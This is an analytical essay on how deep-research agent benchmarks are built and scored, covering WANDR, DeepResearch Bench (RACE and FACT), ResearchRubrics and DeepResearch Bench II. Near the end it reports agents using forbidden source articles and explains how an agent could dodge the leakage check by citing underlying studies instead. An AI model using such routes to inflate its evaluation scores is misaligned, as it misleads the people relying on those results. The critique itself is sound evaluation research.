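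It also makes the questions less like open research. Gupta and colleagues introduce their benchmark with the example of finding all semiconductor companies with a price-to-earnings ratio under 20 and a presence in Southeast Asia. No authority publishes that list, and "presence" could mean a factory or a sales office. Someone compiling the list can confirm each company they find, but would have to examine every semiconductor company in the world to be sure none was missing. BrowseComp's question writers have a similar problem ruling out a second answer, and rubrics can miss important points that their writers didn't think of.

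When two people compile a list independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many items both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose that one person finds 40 items and another finds 36, with 30 in common. The second person found 30 of the first person's 40 items, or 75%. If that person also found 75% of all the items that exist, there are 48 in total. Together the two have found 46, so about two are probably missing. This estimate is too low if both people use the same search engine and overlook the same obscure items. With three separate lists, like those of DeepSearchQA's reviewers, benchmark makers could publish such an estimate with each key.

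An answer key can be open to dispute even when the set of documents is closed. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a long-document benchmark, leaves about 95 counting and listing questions unchanged although a capable system's answers differ from the keys. The reviewers couldn't prove those keys wrong.

Correct answers can also change or become harder to find. The concert question has a closing date, so its answer should stay the same. The Fresno question asks for opening hours in 2024, but a clinic's website normally shows its current hours, so an agent in 2026 may need to find an archived page. Revised statistics can also add a country to the correct list or remove one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their keys can become outdated and need regular review. A frozen corpus avoids this problem, but a list compiled from one will miss anything the saved pages don't cover.

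### WANDR: checking the sources again

Perplexity's WANDR, released in July 2026, has no stored list of correct items. According to a report by the news site MarkTechPost, reposted by gmagazine, the benchmark has 500 tasks that together call for 170,495 records. In one task, the agent must find at least 70 US companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. For each company, it must supply a page about the appointment and another from a listing authority, with the excerpts that support its claims.

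The grader downloads each page again and checks that the excerpts appear there and support every requirement, so an agent can get credit for a company that nobody at Perplexity knew about. Precision measures the quality of the submitted records. Recall measures how much of the requested number the agent delivered, with missing records counting as zero. "Soft" scores give partial credit for a company with incomplete evidence, while "hard" scores count only companies whose records are entirely correct.

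This solves the problem of true items missing from the key, but recall means something different in WANDR than in WideSearch. In the example, the target is 70 companies, so an agent that finds 70 can get full marks even if 300 companies made such an appointment. The agent can also stop at the target without judging whether its list is complete. WANDR tests whether an agent can collect many well-supported items, but it can't show that the agent has found them all.

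Rechecking the source can also produce errors. A false claim can pass if the cited page makes the same mistake, and a true one can fail if the page has changed or the grader can't read it. In their audit of BrowseComp-Plus, Zhao and colleagues' system couldn't confirm that Finland was among the ten OECD countries with the most mammography machines per person, because the 2023 figures appeared only after a user clicked on something on the page. Many official statistics sites work like this.

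Perplexity also sells one of the six systems that it ranks, and that system came first:

| System | Soft F1 | Hard F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Search as Code | 0.363 | 0.133 |
| Anthropic | 0.249 | 0.072 |
| Best result among the others | 0.121 | 0.035 |

The ranking may be right, but Perplexity made several choices that could favour its own product. It based the tasks on how people use its services, which its developers presumably also work to improve. According to the documentation for Perplexity's *WANDR*, the grader uses OpenAI for the judging and fetches pages through Perplexity's own service. If that service can't open a page that a competitor cites, the competitor may lose credit for the record, whereas Perplexity's agent may be less likely to cite such a page. Fetching the failed pages through a second service would show whether this matters.

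Perplexity's reported lead also shrank by about half by the time of the release. In earlier posts collected by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Perplexity said its system scored 0.386 and the next best 0.152. Perplexity may have changed the tasks or the grader in between, or tested a stronger competitor.

Outsiders can repeat the test because the tasks and the grading code are public. At the reported $5.20 per task, running Perplexity's system on all 500 tasks would cost about $2,600, and the other systems and the grader would cost extra. A smaller rerun with a different page-fetching service would be a good start, since it would test the part of the grader that Perplexity controls most directly.

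## DeepResearch Bench: reports scored against a reference report

DeepResearch Bench, which Du and colleagues released in June 2025, uses reference reports because a grader can't check a full report cell by cell, as it can a table. A judge model reads the agent's report next to the reference and scores both. A separate procedure checks whether the cited pages support the report's statements.

Companies use the results in their advertising. According to Machine Heart's *What Does DeepResearch Bench Measure?*, NVIDIA promoted its AI-Q agent at its GTC 2026 conference by citing the agent's first-place ranking and score of 55.95. An agent scores 50 when its reports are as good as the reference reports, so AI-Q's reports were rated better than the references.

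### Topics from users, tasks from experts

Du and colleagues wanted the benchmark to cover the topics people ask about. They took 96,147 anonymised queries from a chatbot with web search and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to pick out those that call for several rounds of searching, some analysis and a report. The model kept 44,019 queries and sorted them into 22 fields, including finance, software, history and travel. The team then divided the benchmark's 100 tasks among the fields in the same proportions.

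The queries determined only the mix of topics. The tasks came from people with a doctorate or more than five years' experience in the field, and the team screened the tasks for quality, clarity and difficulty. Most are probably harder than what a typical chatbot user would ask. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its agent with a task of this kind, in which the agent compares the world's ten leading insurers on financing, reputation, growth, dividends and prospects in China, then names two or three that could lead by assets in future.

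DeepSeek-V3 seems to have filtered loosely, since it kept 46% of all queries and it's unlikely that nearly half of the questions people ask a chatbot need a research report. If many didn't, the mix of topics reflects general chatbot use more than demand for research. Scores for individual fields also mean little, because 100 tasks spread over 22 fields and two languages leave about two tasks per field in each language.

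### How RACE scores a report

The comparison method is called RACE, short for "Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation". It has five steps:

1. **Weights.** The judge model reads the task and divides 100% among four dimensions. These are comprehensiveness (does the report cover the key areas?), insight (does it analyse causes, effects and trends?), instruction-following (does it answer the question?) and readability. The judge repeats this several times, and RACE takes the average.
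2. **Criteria.** The judge writes specific criteria for each dimension and gives each one a weight. In an example from its instructions, the task is about the effect of remote work on commercial property in US cities. Coverage of offices, shops and industrial buildings counts for 20% of comprehensiveness, and differences between cities count for 15%.
3. **Cleaning.** A model removes all links, footnotes and reference lists from the agent's report, because long citations can disturb the scoring.
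4. **Joint scoring.** The judge receives the task, the criteria and both reports. For each criterion, it writes a short comparison and gives each report a score from 0 to 10.
5. **Final score.** A program combines the criterion scores into one weighted total per report and calculates the agent's share of the two totals:

$$S_{\text{final}} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

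The judge's instructions include weights for another example, a study of whether to invest in charging stations for electric cars in the suburbs. With invented scores for two reports, the calculation looks like this:

| Dimension | Weight | Agent's report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8 | 7 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 9 | 6 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
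| Readability | 0.15 | 7 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 8.2 | 7.0 |

The final score is 8.2 / (8.2 + 7.0), or 53.9. Equal weights would give 52.5, so the weighting makes little difference here.

The judge writes the criteria from the task alone, without research, so they can include "differences between cities" but not an important fact missing from its memory. It also scores the reports without searching, after the cleaning step has removed the agent's citations. If one report gives India's electric share as 14% and the other as 4%, the judge can only rely on its memory or on which figure sounds more plausible. A report with many confident errors could therefore score well for both comprehensiveness and insight.

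### Why the scores bunch together

Two equally good reports score 50, and so do two equally bad ones, since 3 / (3 + 3) is the same as 9 / (9 + 9). If the judge gives the agent's report 9 and the reference 6, the agent scores 60. That is a large difference in quality for ten points on the final scale. The table shows the final score for different reports when the reference gets 7:

| Agent's score from the judge | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
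|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 30.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 58.8 |

An agent that improves from 7 ("good") to 9 ("excellent") on the judge's scale gains only about six points. A perfect report can't score above 58.8 unless the judge lowers the reference's score. The judge may do so because it scores the two reports together, and an average report looks worse beside an excellent one.

Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute scores. They liken RACE scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100. But the formula shrinks proportional differences too. If the judge rates a report at 90% of the reference, the report scores 47.4. A score of 45 means the judge rated the report at about 82% of the reference.

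Bunching also makes RACE scores harder to combine with other scores. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of reports of similar quality from DeepResearch Bench and from a benchmark with expert-written rubrics. They let the reports in a pair differ by up to 10 points on RACE and up to 30 on the other benchmark, where one or two criteria can change the score a lot.

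### Gemini as reference, judge and contestant

The reference reports came from Google's deep-research agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the first judge and wrote the criteria and the weights. Du and colleagues then tested the same Google agent alongside three other deep-research agents, using reports collected in late April.

The Google agent scored 48.88, ahead of OpenAI's at 46.98, Perplexity's at 42.25 and Grok's at 40.24. An agent compared with itself should score near 50. The Google agent may have scored slightly lower because the team selected the reference reports for quality, or because of the order in which the judge read them. Either way, its score is weak evidence of how good it is.

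The reference report sets the scoring scale and was not meant as ground truth. RACE doesn't need it to be correct or complete and doesn't automatically penalize an agent for contradicting it, so it is less of an answer key than the lists in DeepSearchQA or the names in BrowseComp. A score above 50 means that the judge rated an agent's reports higher than those of one commercial agent from spring 2025. It doesn't show that the agent can match a human expert, because no expert wrote any of the reference reports.

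Scoring can become circular, as in a comparison by Zhu and colleagues where Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote and judged the reports. Their agent scored 52.51 with this model, while Google's agent scored 49.71 with it. The comparison is still a useful test of scaffolds. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.9 with only a search tool, so the scaffold accounts for most of the difference between a poor score and a leading one. But if Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a flawed analysis because its standard for good analysis is wrong, it may well reward the same flaw when judging the report.

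Judges may also favour the style of their own model family. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later replaced the Gemini judge, Google's 2025 agent still beat OpenAI's, by 2.1 points instead of 3.3, so its lead didn't depend on a Gemini judge. But the reference reports were still Google's, so this result doesn't rule out an advantage for reports built like them.

The references are also getting old. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, from the Chinese company Meituan, describes an evaluation in September 2026 that still used the reports from April 2025. An agent writing about electric cars then can include sales for all of 2025 and two rounds of new forecasts. This would probably earn it a higher score for comprehensiveness, even if it were no better at research than the agent that wrote the reference. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 may therefore come from newer material on the web. The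 makers of DREAM, a later benchmark, directly tested the separate question of how RACE responds to outdated reports.

### FACT: checking the citations

RACE does not check citations, so DeepResearch Bench uses a second method for them, FACT ("Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness"). A judge model first extracts every statement that has a link, along with the link. If several statements with the same link express the same fact, it keeps only one. A program then downloads the text of each cited page, and the judge model decides whether the text supports the statement.

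FACT measures citation accuracy and "effective citations". Citation accuracy is the share of a report's statement–link pairs that the judge marks as supported, averaged across tasks. A report with no citations counts as 0%. Effective citations is the average number of supported pairs per report. On a sample of 100 pairs, the first FACT judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people on 96% of the supported pairs and 92% of the unsupported ones. At those error rates, an agent would score 96% if all its citations were good and 8% if all were bad.

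In the original tests, Perplexity's agent had a citation accuracy of 90.24% and 31.26 effective citations per report, while Google's had 81.44% and 111.21. These figures imply that a typical Perplexity report had about 35 cited statements, 3 of them unsupported, and a typical Google report had about 137, 25 of them unsupported. Someone who wants plenty of leads to follow up might prefer the Google report, but the Perplexity report would be safer to quote without checking, though a few of its citations would still be unsupported.

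A longer report has room for more citations, so the *LongCat* report recommends giving the length alongside the citation count. Citation accuracy leaves out statements with no link, so an agent could raise it by citing only the simplest facts. Like WANDR's page checks, FACT passes errors copied from the cited page and can fail a good citation if the page has changed.

Citation accuracy can be low even when a report scores well on RACE. Zhu and colleagues list LangChain's open-source agent with GPT-5 at 50.60 on RACE, slightly above the reference, but with a citation accuracy of 34.74%. Their own agent also had lower citation accuracy with GPT-5 than with other models. They attribute this to GPT-5's tendency to put several citations at the end of a paragraph, which leads FACT to match statements with the wrong links. If so, part of the low score reflects formatting, though a reader checking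 one sentence in such a paragraph would also have trouble telling which link supports it.

The extraction step can go badly wrong. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, OPPO's AI Agent Team (2025) considered the original tasks too brief. Experts rewrote all 100 with more detail about length, scope and format, and the team ran RACE and FACT again. RACE scores hardly changed, with Google's agent at 50.95 and Perplexity's at 41.62, but citation accuracy was only 57.09% for Google's agent and 5.25% for Perplexity's.

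The team suggests that the harder tasks require stricter citation checking. That can't explain Perplexity's result, because its effective citations stayed almost the same, at 29.31 per report. At 5% accuracy, a typical report would need more than 500 cited statements to reach that number. A fault in extracting or averaging the citations is much more likely than a sharp drop in their quality.

Even the original benchmark's FACT figures have changed. Du and colleagues' later results give Google's agent 78.30% accuracy and 165.34 effective citations, and Perplexity's 82.63% and 31.20. Perplexity's lead in accuracy has fallen from almost nine points to just over four, so citations of these figures should name the version.

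### Do experts agree with RACE?

To test RACE, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise. For each of the 50 Chinese tasks, three of them scored the reports of the four deep-research agents. This gave six pairs of reports per task, or 300 in all. In 214 pairs (71.33%), the same report scored higher under RACE and in the experts' average. The experts agreed with each other 68.44% of the time.

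Du and colleagues emphasise that RACE agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with each other, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. RACE is compared with the average of three people, which is steadier than one person's opinion, while the rate between experts presumably compares individuals. If each expert independently picked the better report 80% of the time, two experts would agree on 68% of pairs, as they did in the study. A fourth, equally accurate expert would agree with the majority of the first three on about 74%.

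That calculation assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. If some were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, the fourth expert would reach only 68%. RACE's 71% falls between the two figures, so the study suggests that RACE is roughly as good as one more expert but doesn't show that it is better than the experts. Roughly matching an expert is still impressive for a method that costs about 13 cents per report.

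It is unclear how well the experts' scores measure quality. The experts spent about an hour and a half on each task, or 22 minutes per report, although Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes. Checking the sources would have taken even longer. The scores probably reflect how complete and insightful the reports seemed, and a polished report with wrong figures could have impressed the experts as much as it impressed the judge.

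On 13 of the 50 tasks, the experts disagreed so much that their scores for the same report varied more than the average scores of different reports. Du and colleagues excluded these tasks when they measured how well RACE and the experts agreed within each task. On the other 37, the average correlation was about 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring RACE, since no method can match experts who don't agree with each other, but about a quarter of the tasks had no clear human ranking to reproduce.

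### Why a 99.54% correlation says little

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 99.54% between RACE's scores and the experts' scores. They first averaged both sets of scores over the 50 tasks for each of the four agents. The correlation therefore compares only four pairs of averages, and doesn't show how closely RACE and the experts agree on individual reports.

A high correlation across four averages is easy to get when two agents are clearly better than the other two. Suppose the experts' averages were spaced like the published RACE scores (48.88, 46.98, 42.25 and 40.24). A grader that gave the top two agents the same score and the bottom two a lower one would have a 96% correlation with the experts' averages, even though it couldn't distinguish Google's agent from OpenAI's.

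The study contains an even clearer demonstration. Du and colleagues tested a plain prompt that asks the judge for an overall score from 0 to 10, with no criteria and no reference report. It agreed with the experts on only 58.89% of pairs, not much better than tossing a coin, but its correlation was 98.89%. Its errors on individual reports mostly cancelled out over 50 tasks. They tried several other versions as well:

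| Method | Agreement with experts | Correlation over four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.33% | 99.54% |
| RACE without any weights | 71.11% | 99.69% |
| Order of the two reports reversed | 69.56% | 97.20% |
| The same criteria for every task | 68.33% | 98.73% |
| No reference report | 66.56% | 97.46% |
| Plain prompt | 58.89% | 98.89% |

The first column is more informative, though chance could easily shift any of its figures by two or three points. RACE's weights contribute almost nothing, since removing them changed the result for fewer than one pair in 300 and slightly raised the correlation. Writing new criteria for each task seems to help a little.

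Removing the reference report lowered pairwise agreement by almost five points, or about 14 pairs. Du and colleagues noticed in early experiments that a judge tends to give uniformly high scores when it reads one report at a time. A second report gives the judge something to compare against, even if that report is far from perfect. This is the best argument for using a Gemini report as the reference, but it would apply equally to a report from another company's system.

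Liu and colleagues also found that judge models do better when they compare reports than when they score each one alone. Their evidence is partly circular, because they used RACE scores to decide which report was better in many of their pairs. People then checked the pairs, but removed only those where they completely disagreed with the RACE result. RACE itself compares reports, so a judge that does the same would naturally be better at reproducing its results. The test without a reference is stronger evidence because it used experts' scores.

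Agreement fell by 1.8 points when the order of the reports was reversed, which could be chance or a sign that the judge favours one position. A position effect would push all agents' scores in the same direction, so it would hardly change the ranking, but it could decide whether an agent scoring near 50 appears to have beaten the reference. Scoring every report in both orders and averaging the scores would remove most of the effect and add only about $13 to the cost of a full test.

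### A new judge in 2026

In April 2026, Du and colleagues announced that they would have to replace the judge because Google was retiring Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. They tested three newer models on the same 200 reports that the experts had scored in 2025 and chose GPT-5.5:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Correlation over four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 71.33% | 99.54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.00% | 89.70% |
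| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.33% | 90.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.00% | 86.76% |

GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on five more pairs than the old judge, but its correlation was almost ten points lower. With only four agents, one average that is slightly out of line can cause such a drop, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a worse judge. For the same reason, the earlier correlation of 99.54% wasn't good evidence that RACE matched expert judgement. Du and colleagues sensibly gave the correlation only a quarter of the weight when they compared the candidates.

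They announced that all three candidates exceeded the agreement between experts, now given as 68.78%, by 1.3 to 3 points. These margins compare the experts' pairwise agreement with each candidate's average across all four measures. On pairwise agreement alone, the margins are 2.2 to 4.2 points.

During May, the team accepted scores from both judges and kept them on separate leaderboards. Since 1 June, it has accepted only scores from GPT-5.5. It also changed the cleaning step to cope better with very long reports, and replaced the FACT judge with GPT-5.4 mini. The agents from the original paper have been through three versions of the scoring:

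| Agent | June 2025 | Later, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | September 2026, with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 48.88 | 49.71 | 49.98 |
| OpenAI | 46.98 | 46.45 | 47.84 |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | 40.46 | 43.05 |

The order is the same each time, which is reassuring, but the latest change of judge, to GPT-5.5, raised scores by different amounts. Perplexity gained 2.6 points, OpenAI 1.4 and Google 0.3. Perplexity's larger gain suggests that GPT-5.5 was not simply favouring OpenAI. At the other end of the leaderboard, the agent Cellcog Max scored 56.67 with the old judge in April and 55.78 with the new one in September. If its reports were the same both times, GPT-5.5 seems to move both high and low scores closer to 50.

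Old and new scores therefore can't be compared directly. The highest score in April was 57.00, from Xiaoyi DeepResearch, and the highest in September was 55.99, from ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch, but the difference doesn't show that the best agents got worse or that Xiaoyi's is better. To find out, someone would have to score both agents' reports with the same judge, which would have to be a newer model because Google's is retired.

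Frozen collections solve the same problem for web pages. A benchmark's tasks, criteria and reference reports can be stored indefinitely, but a commercial judge model becomes unavailable when its provider withdraws it. A judge with downloadable weights would stay available, though it might agree less with experts. The team could also publish a conversion from old scores to new ones, since it has rescored the reports from the original paper. The conversion would be rough because so few agents have both old and new scores.

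### What a score of 55 shows

The *LongCat* report reproduces the official leaderboard of 14 September 2026 and adds Meituan's own tests of four agents with the same judge:

| Agent | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch | 55.99 | Official leaderboard |
| Cellcog Max | 55.78 | Official leaderboard |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 55.25 | Meituan |
| SPIA DeepResearch | 55.12 | Official leaderboard |
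| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54.95 | Meituan |
| Claude (Claude Opus 5) | 53.43 | Meituan |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 50.21 | Meituan |
| Google's 2025 agent | 49.98 | Official leaderboard |
| OpenAI's 2025 agent | 47.84 | Official leaderboard |
| Perplexity's 2025 agent | 43.05 | Official leaderboard |

Meituan's agent leads ChatGPT's by 0.30 points. Near a score of 55, this is about a tenth of a point on the judge's ten-point scale. Meituan says its results don't establish statistical significance and that judges can give the same text different scores. The order of the top five could easily change if the agents wrote their reports again. In spring 2026, different agents took first place by similar margins, with scores of 56.13 in March and 56.23 in April.

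Larger gaps are more reliable. ChatGPT's agent is seven points ahead of OpenAI's agent from 2025: the judge rated its reports at about 122% of the reference, compared with about 92% for the older agent's. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, although newer material on the web may have contributed to it.

The two Google entries are only 0.23 points apart, even though more than a year separates them. The newer agent ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line, so perhaps its reports are no better than those of the old agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it may be better in ways that RACE doesn't measure. For example, making fewer factual errors or choosing more reliable sources would probably not raise its score, because the judge reads the reports without citations. Meituan didn't publish FACT results, which might have shown a difference in the citations.

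The biggest gap in the evidence is for agents that score above 50. All the agents in the human study averaged below 50 in the published results, and the team used the same 2025 reports to choose the new judge. So nobody has tested whether experts, like the judge, would prefer a report from an agent that scores 56 to one from an agent that scores 52, or even to the reference report.

LongCat's agent scored 56.48 for insight and 56.21 for comprehensiveness but 49.96 for readability, slightly worse than the reference report. Meituan admits that the agent's reports "can be lengthy, dense, or repetitive". In the example weights for the charging stations, comprehensiveness and insight together count for 65% and readability for 15%, so an agent can raise its score by adding material even if the report becomes tiresome to read. A busy expert might give readability more weight.

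A new study could settle this with reports from current agents, including some in English, since the original covered only the Chinese tasks. It should give the experts enough time to check the main claims and ask them to compare the agents' reports with the reference as well as with each other. The team has instead put much of its effort into DeepResearch Bench II, which drops the comparison with a reference report and grades reports against fixed rubrics drawn from expert-written articles.

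## ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II: reports scored against fixed rubrics

ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II grade reports against rubrics fixed in advance rather than against a reference report. Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data for AI developers, had people write a rubric for every question in ResearchRubrics. DeepResearch Bench II, from the team behind the original DeepResearch Bench, takes its criteria from articles that experts had already published.

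### Criteria written for each question

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 101 research prompts with 2,593 criteria. Ideas for the prompts came from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions, so the subjects range from machine learning and history to ordinary consumer questions. One prompt asks whether social media has done society more good or more harm. Under its rubric, a report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for mentioning laws or regulation, and loses 4 for uncited blanket statements about mental health.

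Three people worked on each prompt. One drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second sent comments until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. No language model wrote the criteria, because people who start from a model's draft may stay too close to it. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per prompt. The "experts" were people with a strong background in science or engineering who were good at designing such tasks. They chose subjects they knew but weren't necessarily specialists in them, so a historian might disagree with what a history rubric requires.

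The criteria cover explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis, references, communication and following instructions. Implicit requirements are things a well-informed reader would expect but the prompt doesn't mention, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. Weights run from −5 to +5. Sharma and colleagues call a criterion "mandatory" if its weight is ±4 or ±5, but a report that fails one loses only the points for it.

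### A worked example

As in *DRACO*, the score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a town asks whether it should replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the lifetime costs of both kinds of bus | +5 | met |
| Covers charging at the depot | +3 | met |
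| Discusses range in cold weather | +2 | not met |
| Recommends a purchase without stating its assumptions | −4 | met |

The report scores (5 + 3 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2), which is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

Suppose the report also found that the grid operator can't connect the depot until 2031. This may be the most important fact in the report for the town, but it adds nothing to the score because it isn't in the rubric. Another report that missed the grid problem but included a sentence about cold weather would score 60%. The rubric's author could add a general criterion, such as "identifies the main obstacle", but then the judge would have to work out what the main obstacle is.

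Partial credit also changes the score. In one version of the scoring, the judge can mark a criterion "partially satisfied", which counts for half its weight. If the report states some of its assumptions, the judge might mark the fault as partial, and the score rises to (5 + 3 − 2) / 10, or 60%. The strict version treats "partially satisfied" as not satisfied. This removes the credit for partly met merits, but it also removes the deduction for partial faults, so the score here becomes 80%.

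To test the judges, nine people graded 303 reports, three for each prompt. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict. The three judge models scored 0.72 to 0.76 against the human grades with yes-or-no verdicts, and 0.53 to 0.57 with partial credit. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, but part of the drop comes from having three options instead of two. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.

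Agreement also depended on the wording of the criteria. Adding a few short examples to a criterion raised agreement by one to three points, but having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by about 20 points. The human grades presumably refer to the original wording, so the drop shows that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. It doesn't show whether a model can write good criteria from scratch.

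### Criteria extracted from published articles

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, started from the topics of the original benchmark and looked for open-access reviews and reports on similar questions. They chose 132, on subjects such as how birds navigate, the lifetime cost of electric cars and Netflix's strategy for local-language programmes. They kept only articles that required wide reading and analysis but no laboratory experiments, and then made the tasks and criteria in four stages:

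1. A language model read the article and wrote a research task with a list of yes-or-no items.
2. The judge model applied the items to the article itself. If the article passed fewer than 90% of the items on information or on analysis, the language model had probably made some of them up and had to start again.
3. Annotators removed redundant or illogical items and clarified the wording.
4. Specialists in each field checked that the items were essential to the task, agreed with the article and relied only on public information.

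This produced 9,430 items, an average of 71 per task. The average task has about 53 items on information recall, 13 on analysis and 6 on presentation. For subjects that change quickly, the task gives a cut-off date, so newer facts don't make the key wrong.

All items have equal weight, so the overall score depends mostly on recalling facts. The best agent at launch passed 89% of presentation items, 50% of analysis items and 40% of information items, and scored 45% overall.

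Li and colleagues require each rubric item to contain the answer. For example, they accept "stated that labor loss in small cities is due to job-structure mismatch" but not "gave reasons for labor loss". Under the vaguer item, a report with an invented reason could pass unless the judge happened to know the subject. They criticize ResearchRubrics for this weakness. For instance, a judge can use its social media rubric to confirm that a report covers five areas of society, but not that it describes them correctly.

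| | ResearchRubrics | DeepResearch Bench II |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 101 | 132, half in Chinese |
| Source of the criteria | People, for each prompt | A published article, through a language model and reviewers |
| Human work | Over 2,800 hours | Over 400 hours of expert review |
| Criteria | 2,593, about 26 per task | 9,430, about 71 per task |
| Weights | −5 to +5 | All equal |
| Judge's agreement with people | Macro F1 of 0.72–0.76 | 92% of items, F1 of 0.90 |

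The higher agreement for DeepResearch Bench II makes sense, since it is easier to check for a specific statement than to decide whether a report brings its sources together well. But the figure comes from only ten reports, and the two teams may have calculated F1 differently. It also measures only whether the judge applied the items correctly, not whether they were the right items. The specialists' 400 hours come to about two and a half minutes per item, which is long enough to compare an item with the article but not to think hard about whether a good report could leave it out.

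### Good research, or likeness to one article?

A precise item also accepts only one answer. A report that blamed the labour loss in small cities on housing costs, with good evidence, would fail the item about job structure. This follows from Li and colleagues' extraction instructions, which tell the language model that the agent's goal is to produce content "as similar as possible to the human article". The analysis items are meant to check whether the agent reaches similar conclusions.

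Similarity to these articles still has some value, because experts spent weeks or months on them and most were reviewed in some form. If an article reports a well-established fact that answers the question, any good report should probably include it. But experts also choose which studies to discuss, which causes to emphasise and how much detail to give, and another expert might choose differently.

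The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, from Meituan, describes an example task that asks for a review of artificial intelligence in portfolio management. The rubric items come from a published literature review. Meituan's agent planned 19 subsections and added a passage on "Deep Portfolio Theory" that its first plan had left out. It still lost points for omitting Treynor, an economist known for an early measure of risk-adjusted returns, and CPPI, a rule for moving money between safe and risky assets. Specialists would disagree about how serious these omissions are, but they count the same as any other missing item in the score.

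The instructions for writing items include a sample rubric about Peter van Mensch, a Dutch museum scholar. More than 20 of its items each require the title of one publication, including an article called "Museologists in a train to Helsinki". Mentioning this article earns as much credit as explaining one of his theories. The items are fair because the sample task asks for a complete list of his works, but the example shows how easily details can outweigh ideas in the score when every item counts equally.

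Li and colleagues conclude from the low scores that there is a substantial gap between research agents and human experts, but no human expert took the test. The original articles did well on their own items because the second stage required them to pass at least 90% on both information and analysis. A different expert answering the same question without seeing the article might pass 70% of the items, or only 40%. Without such an expert's score for comparison, we can't tell whether an agent that scores 45% is far behind the experts or has merely written a different report.

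Some of the data for a first estimate already exists. For example, two of the source articles review new metals for the wiring inside computer chips. Someone could grade each article against the other's items, after removing those outside its scope. If expert reviews pass only about half of one another's items, an agent that scores 50% would be doing well.

Another remedy is to draw on more than one article. *RubricAtlas* (2026) collects the kinds of analysis that recur across many expert reports and checks which of these a new report completes. This reduces the influence of any one author's preferences, but it can't correct omissions that are common among experts. The score also excludes whether a report's arguments are valid, because the rules for judging validity need more testing.

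A shorter rubric might also help. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which has 21,400 questions and takes many of its criteria from academic survey papers. It has about 7.5 items per question, compared with 71 in DeepResearch Bench II. If those items are the surveys' main points, a report should lose fewer points for differing from the author on details. But with fewer items, each mistake by the judge affects the score more.

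### When the agent finds the source article

Another weakness of extracted rubrics is that the article containing the answers is on the open web. An agent that found and copied it could pass about 90% of the information and analysis items, roughly twice the share that the best agents passed at launch.

Li and colleagues could not control what commercial agents searched, so they listed the forbidden articles in the prompt and had the judge check whether reports used them. In the benchmark's code repository, *DeepResearch Bench II* (imlrz, 2025), the judge scores an item −1 if the supporting sentence in the report relies on a forbidden article. Li and colleagues gave no credit for such items and reported their rate, which was 13.2% for Qwen's agent, 4.5% for Google's agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.2% for Grok's.

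Qwen's agent scored 39%. If the judge had also given it credit for the leaked items, it could have scored about 52% and beaten every other agent.

The check catches only agents that cite the review article. An agent could read the article, follow its references and cite the original studies instead, and the judge would not detect it. A model may also have memorized the article in training. For these reasons, Li and colleagues recommend blocking the articles in the search tool itself. Developers can do this when they test their own agents, but outsiders usually can't with commercial products. The search tool would also need to block copies of the dataset, which is public and contains all the items.

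The ban also makes the task less realistic. The company Mercor runs its own version of the test, and its results page, *DeepResearch Bench II*, states that credit comes only from "independently rediscovering the findings". Someone who needs the answer would prefer an agent that finds the review, checks whether it is current and builds on it. ResearchRubrics avoids this conflict because its criteria don't come from a particular article. But its prompts and rubrics are also public, so an agent could still find the answer key.

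### Scores in 2025 and 2026

When ResearchRubrics came out in November 2025, Google's agent led with 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% under the strict rule. On DeepResearch Bench II, OpenAI's o3 agent came first with 45.4%. Li and colleagues' team has since graded the 2025 reports again with GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lowered o3's score to 43.0%. Meituan tested newer agents with the strict rule on ResearchRubrics and with GPT-5.5 on DeepResearch Bench II, so the fairest comparison is with the older agents' scores under those conditions:

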